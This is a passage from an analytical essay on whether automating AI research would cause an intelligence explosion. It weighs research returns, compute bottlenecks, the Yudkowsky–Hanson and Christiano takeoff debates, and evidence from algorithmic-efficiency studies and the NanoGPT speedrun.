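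A software ratio below 1 would not necessarily rule out acceleration in the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors in which research in one helps the others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. Its estimates are about 65% for feedback through better chip technology and 80% for feedback through producing more chips. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument holds power fixed, so only the 50% estimate applies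 directly to it.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates rely on records of human research, and it is often unclear which research to count. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision, so counting only language researchers misses part of the effort behind these models. Ho and Whitfill think the number of researchers probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise the estimated returns.

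Even with a perfect count, adding a thousand people may not have the same effect on research as adding a thousand copies of an AI. A fast-growing field may have to hire less able researchers, so its headcount can grow faster than its real research effort. Copies of a good AI researcher would all be equally good, which might make their returns higher than the human record suggests. But identical copies might have the same ideas and duplicate more work, which would lower λ.

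Jones's equation may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion might multiply the number of AI researchers by thousands in a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it would predict almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

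Eth and Davidson suggest that growing computing power may also have helped human researchers by making new easy discoveries available at each scale of hardware, because nobody had looked for algorithms that worked at that scale before. On fixed hardware, researchers would use up the easy discoveries and get no new ones, so β could be higher than in the historical data. They also note that the returns ratio must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, but they see no reason to expect this limit to lie just above human ability.

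The estimates are even less informative about intelligence, because they mostly measure efficiency. Smarter AIs might speed up research much more than the efficiency data suggest, but intelligence may also be harder to increase. Ho and Whitfill think accounting for intelligence could raise or lower the estimated returns. The data barely test Yudkowsky's claim that a smarter AI writes a better list, because that claim is about intelligence.

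### The case for a fizzle

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. He thinks neither Chalmers's argument nor similar ones provide it. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of chip density, for instance, now takes many times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

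Thorstad is right that ideas are getting harder to find, but this means only that β is above zero. Progress slows in a closed loop only if β is greater than λ. Chip research needed more and more people, but its returns were high because computing power grew much faster than the research effort. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's estimate that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research halved the cost of computing about seven times, though they think this may be somewhat too high.

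Evidence from the wider economy fits Thorstad's argument better. For US productivity, Erdil and colleagues estimate a returns ratio of only about 0.25, so even if every gain in productivity produced an equal gain in research labour, growth would slow. However, they found little statistical evidence that their measure of research effort affected productivity at all, which makes the estimate much less reliable than it looks. The estimate also covers every industry, while a seed AI needs good returns only in software.

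Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. This objection has the same weakness as the argument for an intelligence fizzle. It would be stronger if he could show that research ability follows the chess rating more closely than it follows the odds of winning.

Steve Newman makes a more informal case in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He imagines a manufacturer that puts its profits into research, becomes more efficient, makes larger profits and eventually takes over the world. Real companies do not manage this, he says, because a dollar of research may return less than a dollar. If a company with annual costs of $10 million spends $5 million to become 3% more efficient, it saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the cost.

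Newman also points out that teachers teach future teachers and better chips run better design software, yet neither feedback loop has led to explosive growth. He says that human intelligence limits teaching and manufacturing limits chips. These loops stay weak because they leave an important input unchanged, whereas a seed AI would be improving its own intelligence. The examples support his general point that every loop meets a limit, but they do not show where an AI's limit would be.

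Newman's more specific reasons for doubt are harder to dismiss. Once AI surpasses people, human writing may no longer be enough to train it. Each further change to a finely tuned system takes more work and achieves less. AI is also unlikely to reach human level at every part of AI research at the same time, so any speedup would be spread out over time. Newman thought AI with elite human ability might double the pace of progress for several years, or only keep the existing pace going a little longer. For AI well beyond human level, he could imagine progress either accelerating rapidly or slowing down.

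He wrote this when GPT-4 was a current model and, in his view, AI did only routine coding and some preparation of training data. That description is out of date, since Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but the argument about increasing difficulty doesn't depend on it.

Newman recommends comparing the pace of AI progress with the growth of research spending. If progress continued only because spending kept growing exponentially, he would count that as evidence against a takeoff. In Jones's equation, however, exponential progress requires exponentially growing research effort whenever β is above zero, even if the returns ratio is 3. The useful comparison is between the two growth rates, which are almost equal on Tadepalli's figures.

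## Fixed computing power as a bottleneck

Those growth rates come from years when AI companies gained computing power as well as staff, whereas the 1998 argument holds computing power fixed. A seed AI that rewrites a routine can time the new version in a moment, but an AI company often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes a lot of computing power. With fixed hardware, a million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but too little computing power to test them.

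Estimates of research returns based on periods when computing hardware was growing can't rule out a bottleneck from fixed computing power. The estimate for the chess engine Stockfish counted tests as research effort, so it largely measured computing power.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if extra amounts of one are of little use without more of the other. Bakers and ovens are an example. They are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often describe both cases with a single formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

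F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour (human or AI) and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight γ represents the importance of computing power, and the exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 (ρ is negative) and substitutes if σ is above 1.

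Suppose the weights are equal, K stays at 1 and L starts at 1, so F starts at 1. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes F = 2/(1 + 1/L). As labour increases, 1/L shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2, so adding research labour can at most double output. With ρ = −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

| Increase in labour | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
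| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling the labour has nearly the same effect in every column, so a company that has only ever doubled its staff would learn very little about what a thousandfold increase would do. The ceiling also depends on the weights. With ρ = −1 and a weight of one fifth on computing power, it would be 5 instead of 2.

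The ceiling limits the pace of research, but a great deal of progress could still happen beneath it. At 5.7 times the original pace, an AI would do nearly six years of research in one year. Once research is close to the ceiling, though, further gains in efficiency no longer speed it up, and ideas keep getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the first doubling of efficiency at the ceiling takes six months, the next three take about 8, 10 and 14 months.

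Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress on fixed hardware would become explosive. If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, labour's weight reduces the benefit of extra researchers, so λ(1 − γ) must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

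The middle case is a common assumption. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used it for computing power and scientists. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) adopts a version by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power. These weights reverse the result of the earlier example, in which λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4. Multiplying λ by the labour weight gives 0.33, which is less than β, so progress slows down instead of accelerating, even though there is no ceiling.

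### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. In their model, σ is the percentage rise in computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. A company that can easily replace people with computers should buy much more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, so its σ would be high.

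Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations from four companies: DeepMind for 2014–2024, OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job postings, and the price of computing came from rental rates for AI chips. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

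Their first specification treats computing power as the input and gives σ = 2.58, so labour could replace it fairly easily. The second instead uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

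The results differ because the price of computation fell steeply while the largest models grew even faster. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs rose, as it would if they could substitute computation for labor. But the cost of one experiment at the scale of the best models rose faster than wages. If computation is measured in experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on it even as its price rose, which is what they would do if they couldn't replace it with labor.

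Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the specifications. The first has better data, but if raw computing power were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second depends heavily on the assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training, which implies that the number of possible full-size experiments never changed. They admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio varied.

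They also report that several robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, and most did. Using only DeepMind's data, for example, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they adjusted how they priced computing power, the first estimate dropped to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. That is slightly on the complements side of 1 but too close to tell, so even the more optimistic specification is less secure than its original estimate of 2.58 suggests.

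Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomized controlled trials next. A trial could give similar researchers different amounts of computing power and compare their progress, which would avoid inferring the elasticity from prices. It would still have to cover a wide range of ratios, because the columns of the table differ little at first.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A company that can keep adding hardware is also a poor test of what happens when hardware is fixed. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand their computing power in proportion.

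### Cheaper experiments and shorter training runs

Eth and Davidson accept in their Forethought paper that fixed hardware could slow an intelligence explosion, but they describe several ways AI researchers might get around this limit.

Better software can ease the bottleneck by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If an improved algorithm could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, any researcher who has one could run experiments at that scale. In the CES formula, effective computing power K would then grow along with research labor L. If both double, F doubles too, however negative ρ is, so F has no ceiling as long as K keeps pace with L.

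Whether better algorithms can make up for fixed computing power depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can keep learning from models the size of GPT-3, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments. If they have to test ideas on something close to the best current model, it doesn't, because they will use the same gain to make the best model better. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve research and training equally, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Their two specifications differ mainly on how large experiments must be, and measuring how often small experiments mislead researchers would help settle the question.

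Eth and Davidson also suggest running smaller experiments and extrapolating. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With ρ = −1, researchers who learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth as large would raise the ceiling from 2 to 20. The ceiling would rise further only if they kept getting better at extrapolating. Similarly, in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed benefit from small experiments does not affect the conditions for an explosion. Companies already use small experiments, so only further improvements would count.

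Extra labour could also make each experiment more informative. AI researchers could look for bugs before a run starts, choose the most promising ideas, stop a run as soon as its result is clear and compare it with every earlier result. A human team short of time probably wastes many experiments, so there is good reason to expect labour to substitute for some computing power. But once every run is well designed, more thought about design won't add much.

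Finally, researchers could concentrate on work that needs less computing power, such as fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model; prompting, which changes its instructions; and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. Eth and Davidson even imagine AI researchers abandoning machine learning to design programs explicitly, without any training. Such programs would be close to the seed AI of 1998, although nobody knows whether they would work.

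Training time is a separate obstacle. Pretraining, the initial training of a leading model, can occupy large data centres for months, and if every round of self-improvement requires it, no round can be shorter than a training run. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can divide an efficiency gain between better models and faster training. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, for instance, developers could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model.

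If developers could repeat this every round, the training runs would take 60, 20, 7 and 2 days, and all the runs after the first would together add only a month. But each round would need another thirtyfold gain, and the AI would have less time to find each one. Eth and Davidson's conclusion that training would delay an explosion rather than prevent it is therefore plausible only if software returns are already high.

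They add that today's training runs are long partly by choice. Developers weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing power and the prospect of cheaper chips. If progress were so fast that a model became obsolete within weeks, developers would accept a weaker model to have it sooner. They could also keep improving scaffolding or doing short fine-tuning runs while the next model trained.

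### How much recent progress came from software

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI has not improved only through larger training runs, so recursive self-improvement may be possible on fixed hardware. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, one participant notes that this total includes the training after pretraining. Another points out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

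This is consistent with an outside estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model from two years earlier with about a thirty-sixth of the computing power. The researchers placed models and benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks.

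Kaplan's comparison of models also supports Eth and Davidson's point about gains after pretraining. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his pretraining loss figures for several OpenAI models, alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training.

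| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points although their losses are nearly the same. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but scored below o1 and o3, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Large-scale reinforcement learning also needs computing power, but these gains show that a developer can improve a model a great deal without repeating pretraining.

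Pretraining has also kept improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022–2025. The effects of better algorithms and larger training runs can't be separated from the loss curve alone, so it is less informative about software than Kaplan's figures.

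All this evidence leaves out the computing power used for research. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations covers the training of each released model, but not the experiments through which researchers found the algorithms. A company could hold its final training runs constant while using far more computing power for research every year. According to a second report by IT之家, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms but still called computing power an important foundation of AI research. Kaplan described it as perhaps the most important resource.

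Some algorithms also give large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in very large ones. If developers discover it early and then buy more hardware, the full fourfold gain looks like software progress, though the gain would have been much smaller on their original hardware.

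Davidson thinks this bias is small if companies measure progress every few months. In another hypothetical example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so the new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. With the computing power of 2025, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson is probably right that the difference is modest compared with the other uncertainties, but in this example it would reduce a returns ratio of 1.3 to about 1, and several published estimates are that close to the threshold.

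### What happens when new chips arrive

Outside the models, computing power is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of newly added AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Yudkowsky's 1998 figure of one doubling every eighteen months equals growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

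A single project can grow faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips by June 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's total in January 2026 at about fifty times that capacity. A successful project therefore had room to expand by renting or buying existing chips, a possibility Yudkowsky had recognised by 2002.

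If labour can replace computing power, growth in computing power speeds up self-improvement but isn't essential to it. Whether the AI stalls then depends on the returns to research and on whether it can find new kinds of improvement when the old ones run out.

If labour and computing power are complements, the AI instead stalls when it can think of its next improvement but lacks the computing power to test it. Greater intelligence would hardly help, but more chips would, because with abundant AI labour the pace of research is roughly proportional to the number of experiments. If computing power for research grew 2.5 times a year, λ were 0.6 and β were 0.4, software efficiency would eventually improve about fourfold a year. That is very fast by ordinary standards, but it is exponential growth at a steady rate, which depends on how quickly the chip industry expands computing power.

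A shortage of experiments eases gradually as chips arrive, so it gives no reason to expect a sudden jump at the end of the stall. This differs from the 1998 low-power case, in which a lean AI waits years for better hardware and then breaks through. A jump would need either a large delivery of hardware or a threshold in the software. With λ = 0.6, a company that opened a data centre with ten times its previous research capacity would immediately make software progress about four times as fast, but the pace would then decline as ideas became harder to find. The wasteful AI of the high-power case would have more room to improve, since removing waste from its code could also reduce the computing power its tests need.

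Limits on computing power could also come from policy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move computing power from research on new capabilities to other uses, such as serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. On that estimate, even a severe shortage of experiments would slow the self-improvement loop without stopping it. However, companies under such a cap could still add chips, which a seed AI on fixed hardware could not do.

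## Large discoveries, small improvements and what smooths progress

A threshold in the software is more plausible if AI improves mainly through a few large discoveries. In September 1998 Yudkowsky told Hanson that the history of AI consisted of a few big wins among many failures. He listed the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat and Lenat's EURISKO. He acknowledged that a field could improve slowly when its principles were right but its computers were too weak, as in voice recognition.

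### The one-page objection

Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and a newcomer who mastered it could write AI programs almost as well as the experts. Newcomers plainly can't do that, so he concluded that AI depends on many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect. He added that Lenat had decided after EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and had turned to collecting small pieces of knowledge in a project called Cyc.

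Yudkowsky wrote most of the page the same day, with a sentence for each of his five examples. He wrote that neural networks capture a pattern in many small trainable elements, so nobody has to program it explicitly. He summarized general relativity in two sentences and said that they take years to understand because they express one very complex insight into a structure that contains many smaller ones. He thought Lenat was simply wrong about Cyc, since the project had failed at all its major goals.

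Hanson's test shows that small insights are necessary, but not how much of the improvement comes from them. A large idea may need a hundred small ones before it works at all. A better test is to remove one improvement at a time from a working system and measure how much worse the system gets. Researchers have since done this for language models.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky also appealed to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. He cited a model by the biologist Allen Orr, in which a population adapts through a few large mutations and many more small ones.

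Hanson noted that Orr's model assumes the best design changes suddenly and then stays fixed while the population adapts, so the first few steps can be very large. If the environment instead keeps changing at varying speeds, all the steps are small. He thought AI fitted the model fairly well because researchers had found the big ideas early and fewer as time went on, although ideas that had to wait for enough computing power to test them kept appearing more steadily. He said none of the ideas had made AI programs ten times as productive on average.

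Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's earlier point that breakthroughs in human history had raised growth rates rather than levels. He thought it conflated several quantities. He argued that evolution had sharply raised human intelligence, which made culture and population grow faster, but that intelligence itself had not kept growing because it did not feed back into evolution. The distinction is fair, but the rise was sharp only by evolution's standards, so it is weak evidence for a jump in AI intelligence that takes weeks.

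Hanson's alternative was also fast. In the 2008 debate, he and Yudkowsky agreed that growth might speed up enormously. Hanson thought past trends pointed to a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times as fast. An economy that doubles every sixteen years would then double every two months at the low end of that range and every six days at the high end.

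Recent AI progress includes at least one change of the kind Hanson described. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI can still advance far in a few years on a faster trend, but people get more warning than they would from a sudden jump in capability.

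### A world of Newtons

Hanson asked why AI should advance in jumps when comparable fields do not. Yudkowsky answered that human research is steady because researchers differ in ability. A field has many competent people, a few creative ones and a genius every few generations. Breakthroughs don't keep building on themselves because each genius has a limited number of insights and eventually passes their prime, and bottlenecks eventually end because another genius comes along.

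He then imagined that all the world's physicists had exactly the same ability. They would not arrive at Newton's theory of gravity until they were all Newtons. The Newtons would have a burst of ideas, use up what a Newton can discover, and make little further progress until they all became Einsteins. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to behave like this because it has a single level of intelligence. He conceded that this wasn't necessarily true, only "more true of an AI than of a human society".

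The argument is stronger for today's AI than that concession suggests, because all copies of a model improve at once when its developer replaces it with a better one. But equally able copies can still have different ideas. A thousand Newtons could work on a thousand different problems, and if enough problems were within their reach, they might not run out before their ability next improved.

AI companies are still more varied than a community of Newtons. Their researchers differ in training and talent and work alongside models of different sizes and generations, so one may solve a problem that another can't. But this variety could shrink. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and if a single model also chose the research directions, a gap in its abilities could hold up the whole company. Running several different models would help, although some would be weaker than the best one.

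### Growth through sharing

Hanson argued that progress is steady because people share improvements. In one of the 2008 posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. The chapter "Shared AI Wins" adds that new technologies first appear in many styles and then converge on a standard. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can reuse one another's work.

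Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could share in this way. If two AIs with different architectures each learn what an apple is, neither can read the other's concept, so it may be easier for each to learn everything for itself. Hanson replied that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they are more interested in writing papers, while companies that sell software work hard at it.

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson traced the disagreement to how much architecture matters. If most developers use similar architectures and their AIs improve mainly by accumulating what he called content, the small modular parts of a system, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but no single project would get far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a long run of architectural insights, each powerful enough to lead to the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it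 about a million times as effective, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. He asked what evidence there was for such a long run.

Yudkowsky answered that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outpace one another than to argue that they will not collectively outpace people. Sharing affects the shape of progress, because one project can get past a bottleneck by using another's solution. But a feedback loop that runs through a whole industry can still have a gain above 1.

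### A slightly worse AI comes first

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. An incredibly intelligent AI should therefore come after a slightly less intelligent one, which would already have transformed the world. An AI that is mediocre at self-improvement should also come before one that is great at it. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

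Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to smooth progress, since people build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't, despite having similar brains. Christiano answered that evolution did not select for the ability to build technology, so this ability could change abruptly as a side effect of selection for something else. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so they should find the intermediate improvements.

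In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that some precursor would exist but denied that it had to come years earlier or have nearly as much effect as what followed. Fermi's pile, for instance, was almost critical an hour before it went critical. DeepMind's program AlphaGo added only a little to known techniques, but it broke the trend in computer Go. He also cited humans as evidence that a small change to a brain can bring a very wide gain in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

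A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argued that simple changes that make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture probably existed, since humans evolved. The remaining dispute is whether AI developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Christiano expected enormous spending on AI research, which makes such an oversight less likely, though spending can't help if nobody has thought of the right idea.

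Yudkowsky also objected that self-improvement has a threshold. He said that a multiplication factor of 0.999 is almost the same as one of 1.001, but the results are very different. The results do differ greatly, but only after many rounds. If both series start with an increment of 1, their totals after 1,000 rounds are 632 and 1,717. After 10,000 rounds they are about 1,000 and 22 million. At three months a round, even the first 1,000 rounds would take 250 years. A sudden change in AI would require short rounds or a factor that keeps rising well past 1.

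Christiano replied that when AI overtakes its human developers, progress should be roughly twice as fast as before, rather than thousands of times as fast. Human researchers already improve AI at some rate, and AI's contribution is growing faster than theirs. When AI's contribution catches up, the total is about double what the researchers contribute alone. He guessed that AI would then need about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. Later doublings could be quicker.

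This is a good argument against a jump that begins from nothing, provided that AI's contribution grows smoothly and developers use it as soon as it helps. Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI for research and then suddenly started. Companies have not held back so far. The argument does not rule out a later jump if AI researchers discover something as important as a new architecture. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the rates Christiano wanted to compare.

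### Where the efficiency of language models came from

If Yudkowsky was right about big wins, a few changes should account for most of the improvement in AI software, with long stretches of minor progress between them. If Hanson was right, many changes should each account for a small share. Because efficiency gains multiply, the simplest way to measure each change's share is by the logarithm of its gain, so that a fourfold gain counts as much as two twofold gains.

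Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most individual changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change of architecture, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older model, but the actual improvement was only 7.9-fold.

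An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the unexplained part of that gain might have come from, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, a standard design for language before 2017, and Transformers, which replaced them, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The researchers extrapolated it to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale of 2023.

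| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Yudkowsky's view predicts this distribution. The Transformer alone equals more than eight of Hanson's doublings, so his 1998 observation that no idea had brought a tenfold gain was a poor guide to later ideas. However, only one change of this size occurred in eleven years, far from the dense series of insights that Hanson said a runaway project would need.

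Large discoveries don't necessarily make progress jump, either. As with the invented architecture in Davidson's example, much of the Transformer's benefit arrived gradually, as companies trained larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an apparently steady flow of new algorithms can be one old algorithm whose advantage grows with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the efficiency of successive models rises by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

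A seed AI on fixed hardware would get the benefit of such a discovery all at once, but the benefit might be much smaller. For training runs of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold. The AI could also fail to recognise a good architecture, because its advantage may look modest in small experiments. Forethought expects the advantage to be clear when computing power is plentiful, since even a badly built Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. Hanson's remark that some ideas have to wait for better computers has held up well.

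These figures depend on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to much larger ones. Many small improvements might explain the 6.5-fold gap between these figures and the earlier estimate. The Transformer also combined several ideas, such as residual connections, so counting it as one discovery is partly a matter of definition. However, there may be more large steps than the table shows. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two later studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, increasing with scale.

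The study also left out improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. The data improved as collections grew and filtering got better, a pattern closer to Hanson's accumulation of content. But their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it misses the largest change in architecture. They also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models.

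### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, records individual steps. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and they build on one another's code. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The early times in the table below come from *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), and the later ones come from a second METR analysis (2026), which covers 82 records.

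| Records | Training time | Average cut per record | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 45 to 7.8 minutes | 18% | 32% |
| 10 to 19 | 7.8 to about 3.2 minutes | 10% | 30% |
| 19 to 82 | about 3.2 to 1.4 minutes | 1.3% | 8% |

The pattern is much closer to Hanson's view. Even the largest cut, at record 5, came from four separate changes submitted together. The 30% cut came mainly from adopting a newly released software library. METR used an AI model to help classify the records by originality, and found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the total 31-fold speedup, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. The one early idea that METR called a breakthrough, a training method named Muon, cut the time by 21% when it first appeared, which was less than the 30% cut that came mainly from the library.

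The steps also shrank, as Hanson expected from Orr's model. The contest set a fixed target and began with code that lagged behind the best research, so the first contestants could make large gains by catching up. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques a 3.0-fold speedup and new inventions a 1.6-fold speedup. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 also borrowed from the contest, later adopting Muon.

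Progress on the NanoGPT speedrun stalled at least once. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to two minutes and twenty seconds. Contestants ended the stall with a series of small improvements rather than a single large discovery.

The contest was very unlikely to produce another advance as large as the Transformer, though, because it started from a Transformer and its rules keep the model small. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found no change in the speedrun whose benefit clearly grew strongly with scale. The speedrun is therefore evidence about progress within an architecture, where small steps dominate, while the comparison with LSTMs shows how much a change of architecture can add. Together, these results fit Yudkowsky's guess that the largest gains come from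 architecture, but they also show that people can make a great deal of progress between changes of architecture without stalling for long.

The speedrun is also a rough test of the Newton argument. Its 38 human contestants are a varied group, and ten of them produced 90% of the speedup. METR estimates that since record 19 they have needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, with no clear trend, but calls this estimate highly uncertain. METR then had six AI models work alone from record 78, spending up to $10,000 on each. The typical model improved quickly at first, then slowed or stopped. Two older models made no real progress, while the best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ended with gains of about 1.5% and 1%.

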